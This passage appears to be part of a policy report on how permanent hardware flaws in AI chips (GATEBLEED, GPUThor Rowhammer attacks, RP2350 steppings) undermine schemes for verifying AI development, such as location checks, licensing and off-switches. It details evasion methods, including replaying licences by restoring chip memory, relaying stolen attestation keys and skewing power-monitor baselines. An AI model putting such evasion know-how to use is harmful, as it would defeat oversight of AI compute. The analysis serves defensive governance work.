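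This way of saving electricity, called power gating, was working as Intel designed it. One possible workaround is to keep AMX powered at all times, which gives up the electricity savings. Another is to make every operation take as long as the slowest one, but AMX would then lose its speed advantage. The researchers say that defences in microcode or the operating system cause heavy slowdowns or higher power use, and call both "unacceptable in production AI deployments".

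That judgement depends on who shares the machine. GATEBLEED gives an attacker little on a server that runs only its owner's programs and answers no outside requests, so the owner could reasonably accept the leak. A cloud company that rents parts of one server to strangers has more reason to disable AMX for some customers. But whoever controls the operating system can reverse that setting, so it is a weaker safeguard than a burned fuse.

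### Error correction on Nvidia GPUs

A workaround may also fail later, when somebody improves the attack. Nvidia's advice on Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, lasted about a year.

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in closely packed rows. Repeatedly opening one row drains some charge from its neighbours, which can turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. An attacker can therefore change data without permission to write to it. Researchers have known of this problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to show that the problem also affects the GDDR6 memory on an Nvidia workstation GPU.

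The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that Nvidia had urged customers to turn on error correction. The GPU appears to store one extra byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. It can use these to repair one flipped bit, or to detect two but not repair them. If three or more bits flip, error correction can change the data to another wrong value.

The advice was sound when Nvidia gave it, because the known attacks flipped so few bits that two almost never landed in the same 16 bytes. Suppose that *N* flips fall at random over *W* blocks of 16 bytes. The expected number of blocks with two flips is then about

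N² / 2W.

A gigabyte has about 67 million such blocks. The table applies this formula to flip rates collected in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which improved on GPUHammer and a later attack called GDDRHammer.

| Attack | Nvidia GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Expected blocks with two flips, per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | 0.004 |
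| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 98 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 1,062 |

Because *N* is squared, a thousand times as many flips produce a million times as many uncorrectable errors. The formula agrees well with the researchers' test of a quarter of a gigabyte on the A5000, where it predicts about 265 double flips and they found 306. The corresponding formula for triple flips, N³ / 6W², predicts 0.5, and they found two. GPUThor did not need to aim its flips at the same block, because a high enough rate puts some in the same block by chance.

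The increase came from using decoys better. The memory has a built-in defence that watches for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, and attackers distract it by opening decoy rows as well. Earlier GPU attacks opened each decoy as often as the rows that mattered to the attack. GPUThor opens the rows that matter up to 6.6 times as often as earlier attacks did.

Lin and colleagues then turned error correction on and attacked an A6000, causing about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. The GPU also permanently retires the affected memory row and substitutes a spare. After 9 such errors in one memory bank, or 512 overall, the GPU reports that it needs replacing. An attacker with no special privileges can therefore use up the spare rows on someone else's hardware.

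The team also took over the computer with error correction on. Error correction missed some triple bit flips. The attack could also use double flips, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting one, and programs can use the corrupted data until then. A driver update might shorten that delay, but it would not prevent the crashes or catch the triple flips.

The GPUThor researchers used Rowhammer to flip bits on four GPU models, but tested error correction only on the A6000. The other three were in a cloud whose provider did not let customers turn error correction on, so those customers could not have followed Nvidia's advice to use it against Rowhammer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly credits the researchers with breaking error correction on all four.

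The researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia published a notice on 21 August. According to The Next Web, Nvidia advises combining error correction with the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Nvidia also recommends watching error reports and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers assumed that the IOMMU was already on, so turning it on does not by itself stop GPUThor. They recommend not sharing a GPU between customers who do not trust each other, which is more effective but makes each customer's computing more expensive. This does not help if a customer runs untrusted code on their own GPU.

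OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power between research institutions, noted in its warning that GPUThor had no CVE number. Administrators who track flaws only by CVE number could miss it.

Nvidia and the researchers found no bit flips from GPUThor in HBM, the stacked memory on Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs. The Next Web relays a report that a takeover could still work on one of these GPUs, the A100, because its error correction is of the same class. An attacker would first have to flip bits in the A100's memory, which nobody has reported doing with GPUThor. For the affected GPUs, the researchers see no complete fix without new hardware. Future memory would need to correct several flipped bits at once, or count how often each row is opened and refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

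### Making a corrected chip

When workarounds are not enough, the manufacturer has to produce a new stepping. How much work this takes depends on which layers of the chip change. A factory builds the transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring above them, using separate masks for each layer.

The cheaper kind of revision, called a metal spin, changes only the wiring. The manufacturer keeps the transistor masks and replaces some of the metal masks. If the factory has kept wafers with finished transistors in reserve, it can use those too. A metal spin can only reconnect transistors that are already on the chip, so designers often scatter unused ones across it.

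A larger change needs new transistors and new masks for most or all layers. Designers have to lay out the affected parts again, check that signals still arrive on time, and repeat much of the testing. Restoring replay protection to Intel's memory encryption would need this kind of revision.

Boot ROM code is often among the easier things to change in new silicon. If the designers put the code in a metal layer, they can rewrite it by changing connections without changing any transistors. Raspberry Pi did this with the RP2350, the microcontroller whose fuses and boot ROM contestants attacked in its 2024 hacking challenge.

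### The RP2350's second version

The RP2350 went on sale in August 2024 in a version called A2. The corrected version, A4, came out on 29 July 2025, according to CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025). That was seven months after the challenge closed. Between the two versions, Raspberry Pi made another, A3, to test some of the fixes.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes A4 as a metal spin. A picture of the changes shows many packed together in the boot ROM and others scattered across the chip.

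| Problem in A2 | Location | Result in A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three security flaws found during the challenge | Boot ROM | Fixed with new code |
| Wrong reading after a loss of power | Circuit around the antifuse memory | Fixed with new wiring |
| Secrets readable with an ion beam | Antifuse cells | Not fixed |
| Unwanted current leaking through input pins | Pin circuits | Fixed with a small change |
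| Several errors unrelated to security | Various | Not fixed, but workarounds exist |

Aedan Cullen's attack used the flaw in the second row. Raspberry Pi addressed it by changing the circuit around the memory block and leaving the block itself alone. That approach could not stop the ion beam attack, which reads the memory cells directly, so device makers have to store their secrets in a form that is harder to read, as they could already do on A2.

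Raspberry Pi also left some ordinary errors in place where fixing them would have required "complete reimplementation of the design". A manufacturer planning a stepping has to weigh each fix against the delay and the risk of new mistakes. The A4 boot ROM has additional defences against future attacks, but those defences are also new permanent code. When Raspberry Pi released A4, it had no plans for an A5, though it accepted that people might find more vulnerabilities.

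The RP2350 is a favourable case because it is a small chip, its most serious flaws were in the boot ROM or nearby wiring, and Raspberry Pi had paid people to find them early. For GATEBLEED, NC State expects that a redesign would take years to reach new CPUs, because Intel would have to change how a major part of the processor manages its power.

### The chips that stay in use

A new stepping does not fix chips already sold. By the time A4 appeared, Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350, and other companies had built the chip into their products. The new version fits the same circuit boards and runs the same software, but few owners will unsolder a chip that costs about a dollar. They are more likely to replace the whole device or keep using it.

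Flawed chips can also keep reaching customers after a corrected version is available. Raspberry Pi stopped making A2 and withdrew its remaining stock from sale. It planned to use about 30,000 A3 chips, which have only some of the fixes, in its own Pico 2 boards. One customer commenting on the announcement said that a reseller would not offer A4 boards until it had sold its A2 boards. A buyer can identify the version from the marking on top of the chip, but may not see it before the board arrives.

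The number of flawed chips in use may not fall for years after a manufacturer switches to a corrected version. Suppose it sold the flawed chip for two years before the switch, and every chip lasts five years. The oldest flawed chips will go out of use three years after the switch, and the newest five years after it. During those first three years, flawed chips become a smaller share of the total as corrected ones arrive, but attackers have just as many vulnerable machines to target.

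Replacing the chips early would shorten this period, but the cost rises with the number sold. Nintendo had shipped more than 14.8 million consoles when the Tegra flaw became public, according to Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable*. Temkin suggested that owners move to other devices where possible, but most had bought a Switch to play games and lost little from the flaw. Replacing an AI chip would cost far more than replacing a console.

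An owner who wants to exploit a flaw has the opposite incentive. They can keep the old chips running after everyone else has replaced theirs, and may be able to buy more second-hand.

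## What AI verification schemes require of the chip

Several of the schemes governments are considering for checking on AI development take their evidence from the chip owner's hardware, so governments have to plan for owners who would gladly keep a flawed chip.

Export rules are the most immediate reason to want chips to report on themselves. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the rules provide no way to track a chip after its first sale. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with the company's chips into China.

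The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators depend on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

The other reason is mistrust between rivals. O'Gara and colleagues argue that companies or states that suspect each other of breaking an agreement have a reason to race ahead, and that reports both sides can verify would weaken that reason. Chips are convenient to check because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

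### Four proposals and the parts they rely on

The simplest proposal is a signed record of the work a chip has done. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the chip signs the totals with its attestation key. A verifier can add up the records from a data centre to estimate how much computation went into a model. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the metering designs against an uncooperative owner. Owners can also cheat without tampering with the meters, by leaving chips out of the records or splitting up the work. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a large language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

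To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 17 milliseconds or less, the chip must be less than 2,550 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the reply can't have come from Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply, but the regulator can treat a long delay as a sign that the chip may have moved. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a private fibre line could make a chip seem closer than it is if the regulator estimates distance from normal internet speeds, which are slower than light.

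A location check locates whichever device holds the attestation key. An owner who has extracted the key from a GPU can copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, leave that computer there to answer the server, and move the GPU anywhere.

Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it has a current licence from a regulator. The owner can deliver the licence as a small file, so the chip needs no internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

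Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, an off-switch built into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. Each block counts down an allowance and disables its logic when the allowance reaches zero, unless it receives a new licence. A block is estimated to need up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add defences against fault injection and power measurement.

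The blocks would keep working even if an attacker took over the firmware. But all 10,000 would share any mistake in their design, and no update could correct it. Each block also has the regulator's public key in read-only memory. The blocks would accept forged licences for the rest of the chip's life if the matching private key leaked or someone learned to forge the elliptic-curve signatures they check. Petrie's firmware version stores the key in the firmware, where an update could replace it.

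| Proposal | Secure boot | Persistent memory | Attestation key | Clock or counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed work records | Protects the metering firmware | Keeps totals through a restart | Signs the records | Counts the work |
| Location checks | Keeps altered firmware away from the key | Holds the key or its seed | Signs the replies | Times the replies, on the server |
| Offline licensing | Protects the licence check | Records used licences and the lowest firmware version | Shows that the check is installed | Counts the cycles used |
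| Built-in off-switch | Not needed by the blocks | Holds the regulator's public key | Not needed by the blocks | Counts down each block's allowance |

The verifier would not notice any of the following failures. If secure boot fails, the verifier may believe that a chip is still running metering or licence-checking code that the owner has removed. If the owner can restore old contents to the persistent memory, or if the counter is slowed, the verifier may believe that the chip has stopped or has done only a fraction of its actual work. If the attestation key leaks, the verifier may accept statements from another computer that has a copy of the key.

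Even if all these parts work, the verifier may be wrong about which GPU did the computation. Chuang and colleagues showed this by presenting the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own.

### How one licence could last indefinitely

Petrie's example licence names one chip, has a serial number and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed for a data-centre GPU, it lasts just under a week. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

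1. It looks for a licence with its own device number, a valid signature from the regulator, and a serial number higher than any it has used.
2. It records the serial number as used.
3. It adds the licence's cycles to its allowance and starts work, reducing the allowance as it runs.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts and returns to step 1.

Suppose the highest serial number in the chip's memory is 40, and the owner has just received licence 41. If the owner restores an old copy of the memory after licence 41 runs out, the highest number is 40 again and the chip accepts licence 41 a second time. Doing this about 270 times would keep the chip running for five years. If the regulator had refused to issue licence 42, it would believe the chip had been idle for almost all of that time.

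The chip must also store the lowest firmware version it may run. If a firmware update adds licensing, chips already sold will have older firmware that the manufacturer signed and that doesn't check for a licence. An owner who can reinstall that firmware can run the chip without a licence. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the minimum version when they install the update, and to prove through attestation that they have done so.

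Blown fuses can't be reset, so Petrie suggests recording used licences in them too, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If 60 fuses must last five years, each licence must cover a month. A regulator that learns of a smuggled chip might have to wait a month for it to stop, or longer if the owner has saved up licences. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests requiring attestation that the chip has used its old licences before the regulator issues more.

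Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip would not have to remember used licences, because an old reply would contain the wrong number. This works only if the owner can't make the numbers repeat. Google's researchers did this on AMD processors with forged microcode. The chip would still need a reliable record of its minimum firmware version.

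Petrie, who did not have access to the details of any AI chip's design, estimates that a manufacturer could build a firmware prototype in three months and a more robust version in six. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, so Petrie infers that the chip has the most important features. Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips.

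### When the adversary owns the chip

Whether Petrie is right depends on the adversary, and Ansari distinguishes three tiers:

- Tier 1 consists of companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting. Ansari expects them mostly to modify firmware, disguise their workloads or exploit mistakes in the licence check, and considers existing techniques such as secure boot adequate in principle.
- Tier 2 consists of well-funded groups other than states, operating where the authorities leave them alone. They could use commercially available equipment to disturb a chip's voltage or to infer its secrets from power use.
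- Tier 3 consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. They could rewire a chip with a focused ion beam or, more seriously, plant a back door in a whole production run.

Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating cost more than compliance for Tiers 1 and 2 and, for Tier 3, leaves evidence that inspectors can find. On this view, even a state could not afford to probe or edit thousands of chips one at a time.

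That is convincing for circuit editing, but when every chip of a model shares a secret, as AMD's Milan processors do, an attacker needs to do the laboratory work on only one of them. A state could do that work and pass the result to companies in Tier 1. Companies can already carry out some physical attacks themselves, including the one that Chuang and colleagues used to steal Intel's attestation keys.

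Searching for a flaw would be far too expensive for a thief with one stolen phone, but a state can spread the cost over many chips. If a state spends $20 million to find a flaw and $100 per chip to exploit it, attacking 50,000 chips costs $500 each, a small fraction of the price of an AI chip.

Tamper evidence also has limits. Cutting into a chip leaves marks, but an owner can unplug a memory interposer before inspectors arrive, and a voltage fault may leave no trace. Evidence also deters only those who mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues, using a classification from earlier work, distinguish adversaries who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden from those who don't care about being discovered. A state that has decided to abandon an agreement may be in the second group.

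The longer a chip stays useful, the more time its owner has to find flaws in it. Shen and Qin's attack on Milan came five years after the voltage attack on the same chips.

Secrecy probably matters even more. In ordinary security, many people who find flaws have reasons to report them, such as prizes, publications or the safety of their own systems. A chip owner who wants to evade a verifier would lose the advantage of a flaw by reporting it. A verifier therefore can't conclude from a lack of reports that nobody has found a flaw.

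### The Chip Security Act

The US proposal closest to becoming law concerns chip location. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. They wrote that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act among the bills the House included in the defence bill.

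The defence bill contains two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the act's March version. One year after enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. It would have to use techniques already feasible at enactment, so the first requirement would not demand new circuits.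 The Commerce Department would also have to make a rule for reporting failed checks and signs of tampering.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The March version gives officials two years to assess them, then up to two more to decide whether to require them. The May 2025 version allowed one year for the assessment, and only 180 days for the basic mechanism. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, suspects that industry pressure caused the delays. If officials used all the time allowed, chips sold over the next four years might still rely on today's roots of trust.

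The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could implement tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

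Nvidia has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that it could indicate which country a chip is in. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Ansari's assessment supports Foster, rating software location checks as achievable in the near term. It cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

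### Would a mandated control be a permanent flaw?

Nvidia argued in 2025 that a kill switch hardwired into a chip would be a permanent flaw that users couldn't control and that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the customer manages.

The objection is strongest against off-switches in the circuit. They would add permanent logic to every chip, including those of honest owners, and a mistake in that logic could shut down working data centres. Ansari adds that whoever controls the licences has political leverage over every country that imports the chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's hostility to the proposed export measures in July. A switch under American control would be even harder for importing countries to accept.

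How an attacker could misuse a switch depends on its design. If a chip obeys a remote command to shut down, someone who steals the signing key can disable it. Under a licensing scheme, a stolen key would only let the thief issue licences and keep chips running. To stop other people's chips, the attacker would have to block new licences until the old ones expired, perhaps by attacking the regulator's servers. Petrie proposes that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each licence, so that no single stolen key or uncooperative government would determine whether it is issued. Ansari describes another design, which would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it.

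Proponents also warn against waiting. O'Gara and colleagues note that factories are producing growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms, and that these chips will be harder to govern later. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely. Petrie would start with firmware and move to stronger hardware later, using the same licences. Manufacturers might benefit too, because a government that could check where chips are and how owners use them might allow sales to countries it would otherwise exclude.

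Nvidia's objection is much weaker against the location checks in the Chip Security Act. A check in firmware can use the attestation key the chip already has, and the manufacturer can fix mistakes in the new code with an update. The check adds little that is permanent, but it inherits any flaw in the existing boot ROM, fuses and key storage.

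## Building verification that survives a flawed chip

Checks that run on the owner's chip inherit its permanent flaws, so a verifier also needs evidence from elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features in the AI chips. Two use separate devices, which either tap network cables or measure quantities such as power draw. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

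Verification features in the chip would give the most detailed view, because they can record which code and data the chip uses. But Baker and colleagues expect that, without major effort, these features "will likely have irreparable design flaws that allow them to be circumvented". Their main reason is that the same chip has to do the AI work and report on it. Customers buy the chip for its speed, and extra protection may slow it down or delay its release. The verifier may distrust the chip's designer or factory, and the chip then spends years in the owner's hands. Security academics also told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

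Baker and colleagues say that existing features may prove secure enough. Since they wrote this in July 2025, researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with a memory interposer and recovered the root seed of AMD's Milan processors. Neither attack extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU, so existing features may still prove secure enough on the chips that do most AI work.

### The cost of replacing the chips

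Baker and colleagues illustrate what replacing flawed chips could cost by pricing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each, for a total of $120 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports newer figures from Nvidia, which disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI also estimates the prices of these GPUs.

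| Chips to replace | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Baker and colleagues | 4 million | $30,000 | $120 billion |
| Hopper, to October 2025 | 4 million | $25,000 | $100 billion |
| Blackwell, to October 2025 | 3 million | $33,000 to $49,000 | $99 to $147 billion |
| Hopper and Blackwell together | 7 million | | $199 to $247 billion |

Sales have grown quickly since then. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. If revenue in the quarters between never fell below that year-earlier level, customers spent at least $260 billion over the year. Computing hardware has usually made up about four fifths of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and at that share the total replacement cost would now be above $400 billion.

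The true loss would be smaller, because a single flaw might affect only one generation of chips and owners replace chips every few years anyway. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings, some of which an owner might also have to change. Production could be a bigger obstacle than money. The original $120 billion is only slightly more than Nvidia's data-centre customers now spend in a quarter, but the factories that would make the replacements are already busy with new orders.

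### Watching the network cables

A separate monitoring device can also have a permanent flaw, but the verifier can swap it without touching the GPU. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It handles outgoing traffic as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries none either.
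2. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The owner stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The owner must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that declared work generated it.

Some header fields need random values, and whoever chooses them could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two numbers. Passive optical splitters, which divert part of the light in a fibre, let each side watch what the other's processors send. The two sides never have to trust the same processor, so they don't need to agree that any particular chip is free of flaws and back doors.

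Random checks work well even on a huge volume of traffic. If the owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. GPUs can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an owner can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak.

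Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. Nobody has tested the full design in hardware. The design also depends on guards or cameras to rule out a hidden cable or radio link. Because it taps only the outside connection, it can detect the results of secret training as they leave, but not the training itself. Taps between individual AI chips could detect the training, but Baker and colleagues note that the most thorough version would require redesigned communication hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip.

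### Watching the power supply

A chip draws power in different patterns when it trains a model and when it answers questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

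It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time. The GPU answered requests for less than half an hour, too little to show how often a busy data centre would set off false alarms.

The owner could not control the sensor, which was outside the GPU, but could control the recordings of permitted work. The monitor set its alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of these recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to them raised the threshold enough to hide the best-disguised training completely, without causing any alarms on permitted work. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. Inspectors would have to watch the owner make the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

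Kimpson's disguises were not tuned to beat the detector, and the model on the GPU was tiny by current standards. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered a more capable opponent and asked how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could miss. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the owner controls. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, they calculated that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one.

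That is almost no limit. Re-running the declared work and applying the tightest restrictions on how the machine operates lowered the bound to 0.059. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the owner could still hide the output of about 590. A power meter is therefore much more useful when combined with other checks, and better suited to agreements that can tolerate small violations.

Precision also affects the cost of verification. Baker and colleagues think small error margins might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

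### Re-running samples on trusted machines

A verifier can check that declared work happened by repeating part of it. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in trusted clusters, small groups of machines that both sides help to secure. The verifier supplies and guards the chips, so the results are reliable. The owner controls what leaves the building, so the verifier learns whether the work complied but cannot take the model or its training data. The owner might search staff on their way out and surround the room with a metal screen to block radio signals.

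The verifier needs to repeat only a sample of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers checking an AI provider, gives the example of someone tampering with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work. Checking 10 blocks at random finds the tampering about 65% of the time. By the same arithmetic, checking 30 would find it about 96% of the time.

Re-running can't reveal work the owner never declared, so it needs taps or sensors alongside it. An owner might also construct a false record that passes the sampled checks, and Baker and colleagues consider defending against this an open problem.

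Choosing chips for the trusted cluster is also difficult. Results are easiest to compare if the verifier uses the same chip model as the owner, but then both sets of chips have the same flaws. The verifier could ask the owner to convert the code for different hardware, or simulate the owner's chip in software, though one expert put the overhead of simulation at around 10,000 times. It may be better to manufacture a small batch of corrected chips for the cluster. For illustration, 1,000 GPUs at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, plus the cost of designing the new stepping.

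### Seals, cameras and inspections

Some flaws are dangerous only if the owner can reach the hardware unobserved. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether anyone has opened the server, and a stronger kind destroys the chip when it detects an intrusion. Either would make it much harder to fit a memory interposer secretly. Cameras can monitor the machines between inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's do at nuclear sites.

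In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access for inspectors can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A secure processor in a protective enclosure, which could be added to existing chips, might take up to two years to design and test. The main drawback of inspections is political, since governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require its members to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use.

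A seal can't prevent the use of keys stolen before the inspectors arrived. An owner who had a server for a year could already have copied its attestation key, and would then need no further access to the machine. Seals also don't stop software attacks, such as Shen and Qin's on Milan, which an owner could carry out remotely. Inspectors would have to control the firmware and the remote management system as well as the room.

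### Certificates from the organisation that holds the machine

A remote customer can't see any seals or cameras, and ordinary attestation doesn't reveal who is guarding a machine. Sakurai designed TEE Anchor to add this information. For each processor it holds, an organisation reads the unique identifier from data signed by the chip's manufacturer, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. The customer runs the usual attestation and checks that the identifier in the chip's report matches the one in the certificate.

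This defeats an attacker who steals the key from a processor at home and uses it to pose as a machine in a well-guarded data centre. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the home processor's identifier, for which the data centre has issued no certificate. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

TEE Anchor needs no new hardware, and in Sakurai's tests it added about 5 milliseconds to each check. Similar schemes that rely on a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component, can take 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a signed statement.

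Like Intel's platform certificates, the scheme works only if the verifier trusts the organisation to guard its machines. A state or company under inspection could issue valid certificates for servers with interposers attached.

An inspectorate could issue the certificates instead, after sealing each server. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes, already does something similar. Its members witness where a machine is, then vote on whether to add it to a shared register. Sakurai counts the extra work as a disadvantage, but a verifier that distrusts the owner needs independent witnesses. The certificate would still cover only the machine's location and custody. If the owner had copied the chip's key before the inspectorate sealed the server, reports forged with that key would carry the right identifier.

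### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal a violation even if every chip reports false data. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and ran the data centres. A whistleblower programme could let some employees read what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in private. It could also offer anonymity and rewards. In interviews, inspectors would ask staff a narrow set of agreed questions and look for inconsistencies.

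Both methods are cheap and need no new technology. They work less well if a government confines the secret to a few loyal people and watches them closely. Exploiting a known chip flaw may not take many people, though running a large secret training project on the affected chips probably would. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Intelligence agencies can operate without the owner's cooperation, but they may be unable to show their evidence to other countries.

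### When two layers have the same weakness

Using several layers of verification helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that two layers each miss 20% of violations. If their failures are independent, both layers miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of violations. If a single hardware flaw causes all the failures in both layers, both miss the same 20%, so the second layer adds nothing.

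Now suppose that a shared flaw defeats both layers in 10% of cases, and that each layer's other misses are independent. If each layer still misses 20% of violations in total, it misses one in nine of the violations in the other 90% of cases. Both layers then miss the same violation in 10% + 90% × (1/9)², or about 11%, of cases.

| Layers in use | Violations missed by all of them |
|---|---|
| Two, with independent failures | 4% |
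| Two, with a flaw in common that defeats both in 10% of cases | 11% |
| The same two, plus a third that has the same flaw | 10% |
| The same two, plus interviews that miss half of all violations | 6% |
| Two, with all failures caused by one flaw | 20% |

Adding unreliable interviews improves verification more than adding a third technical layer that shares the existing layers' flaw, even though that layer is far more accurate on its own. For example, a location check and a signed work record both depend on the chip's attestation key, so they are not independent evidence.

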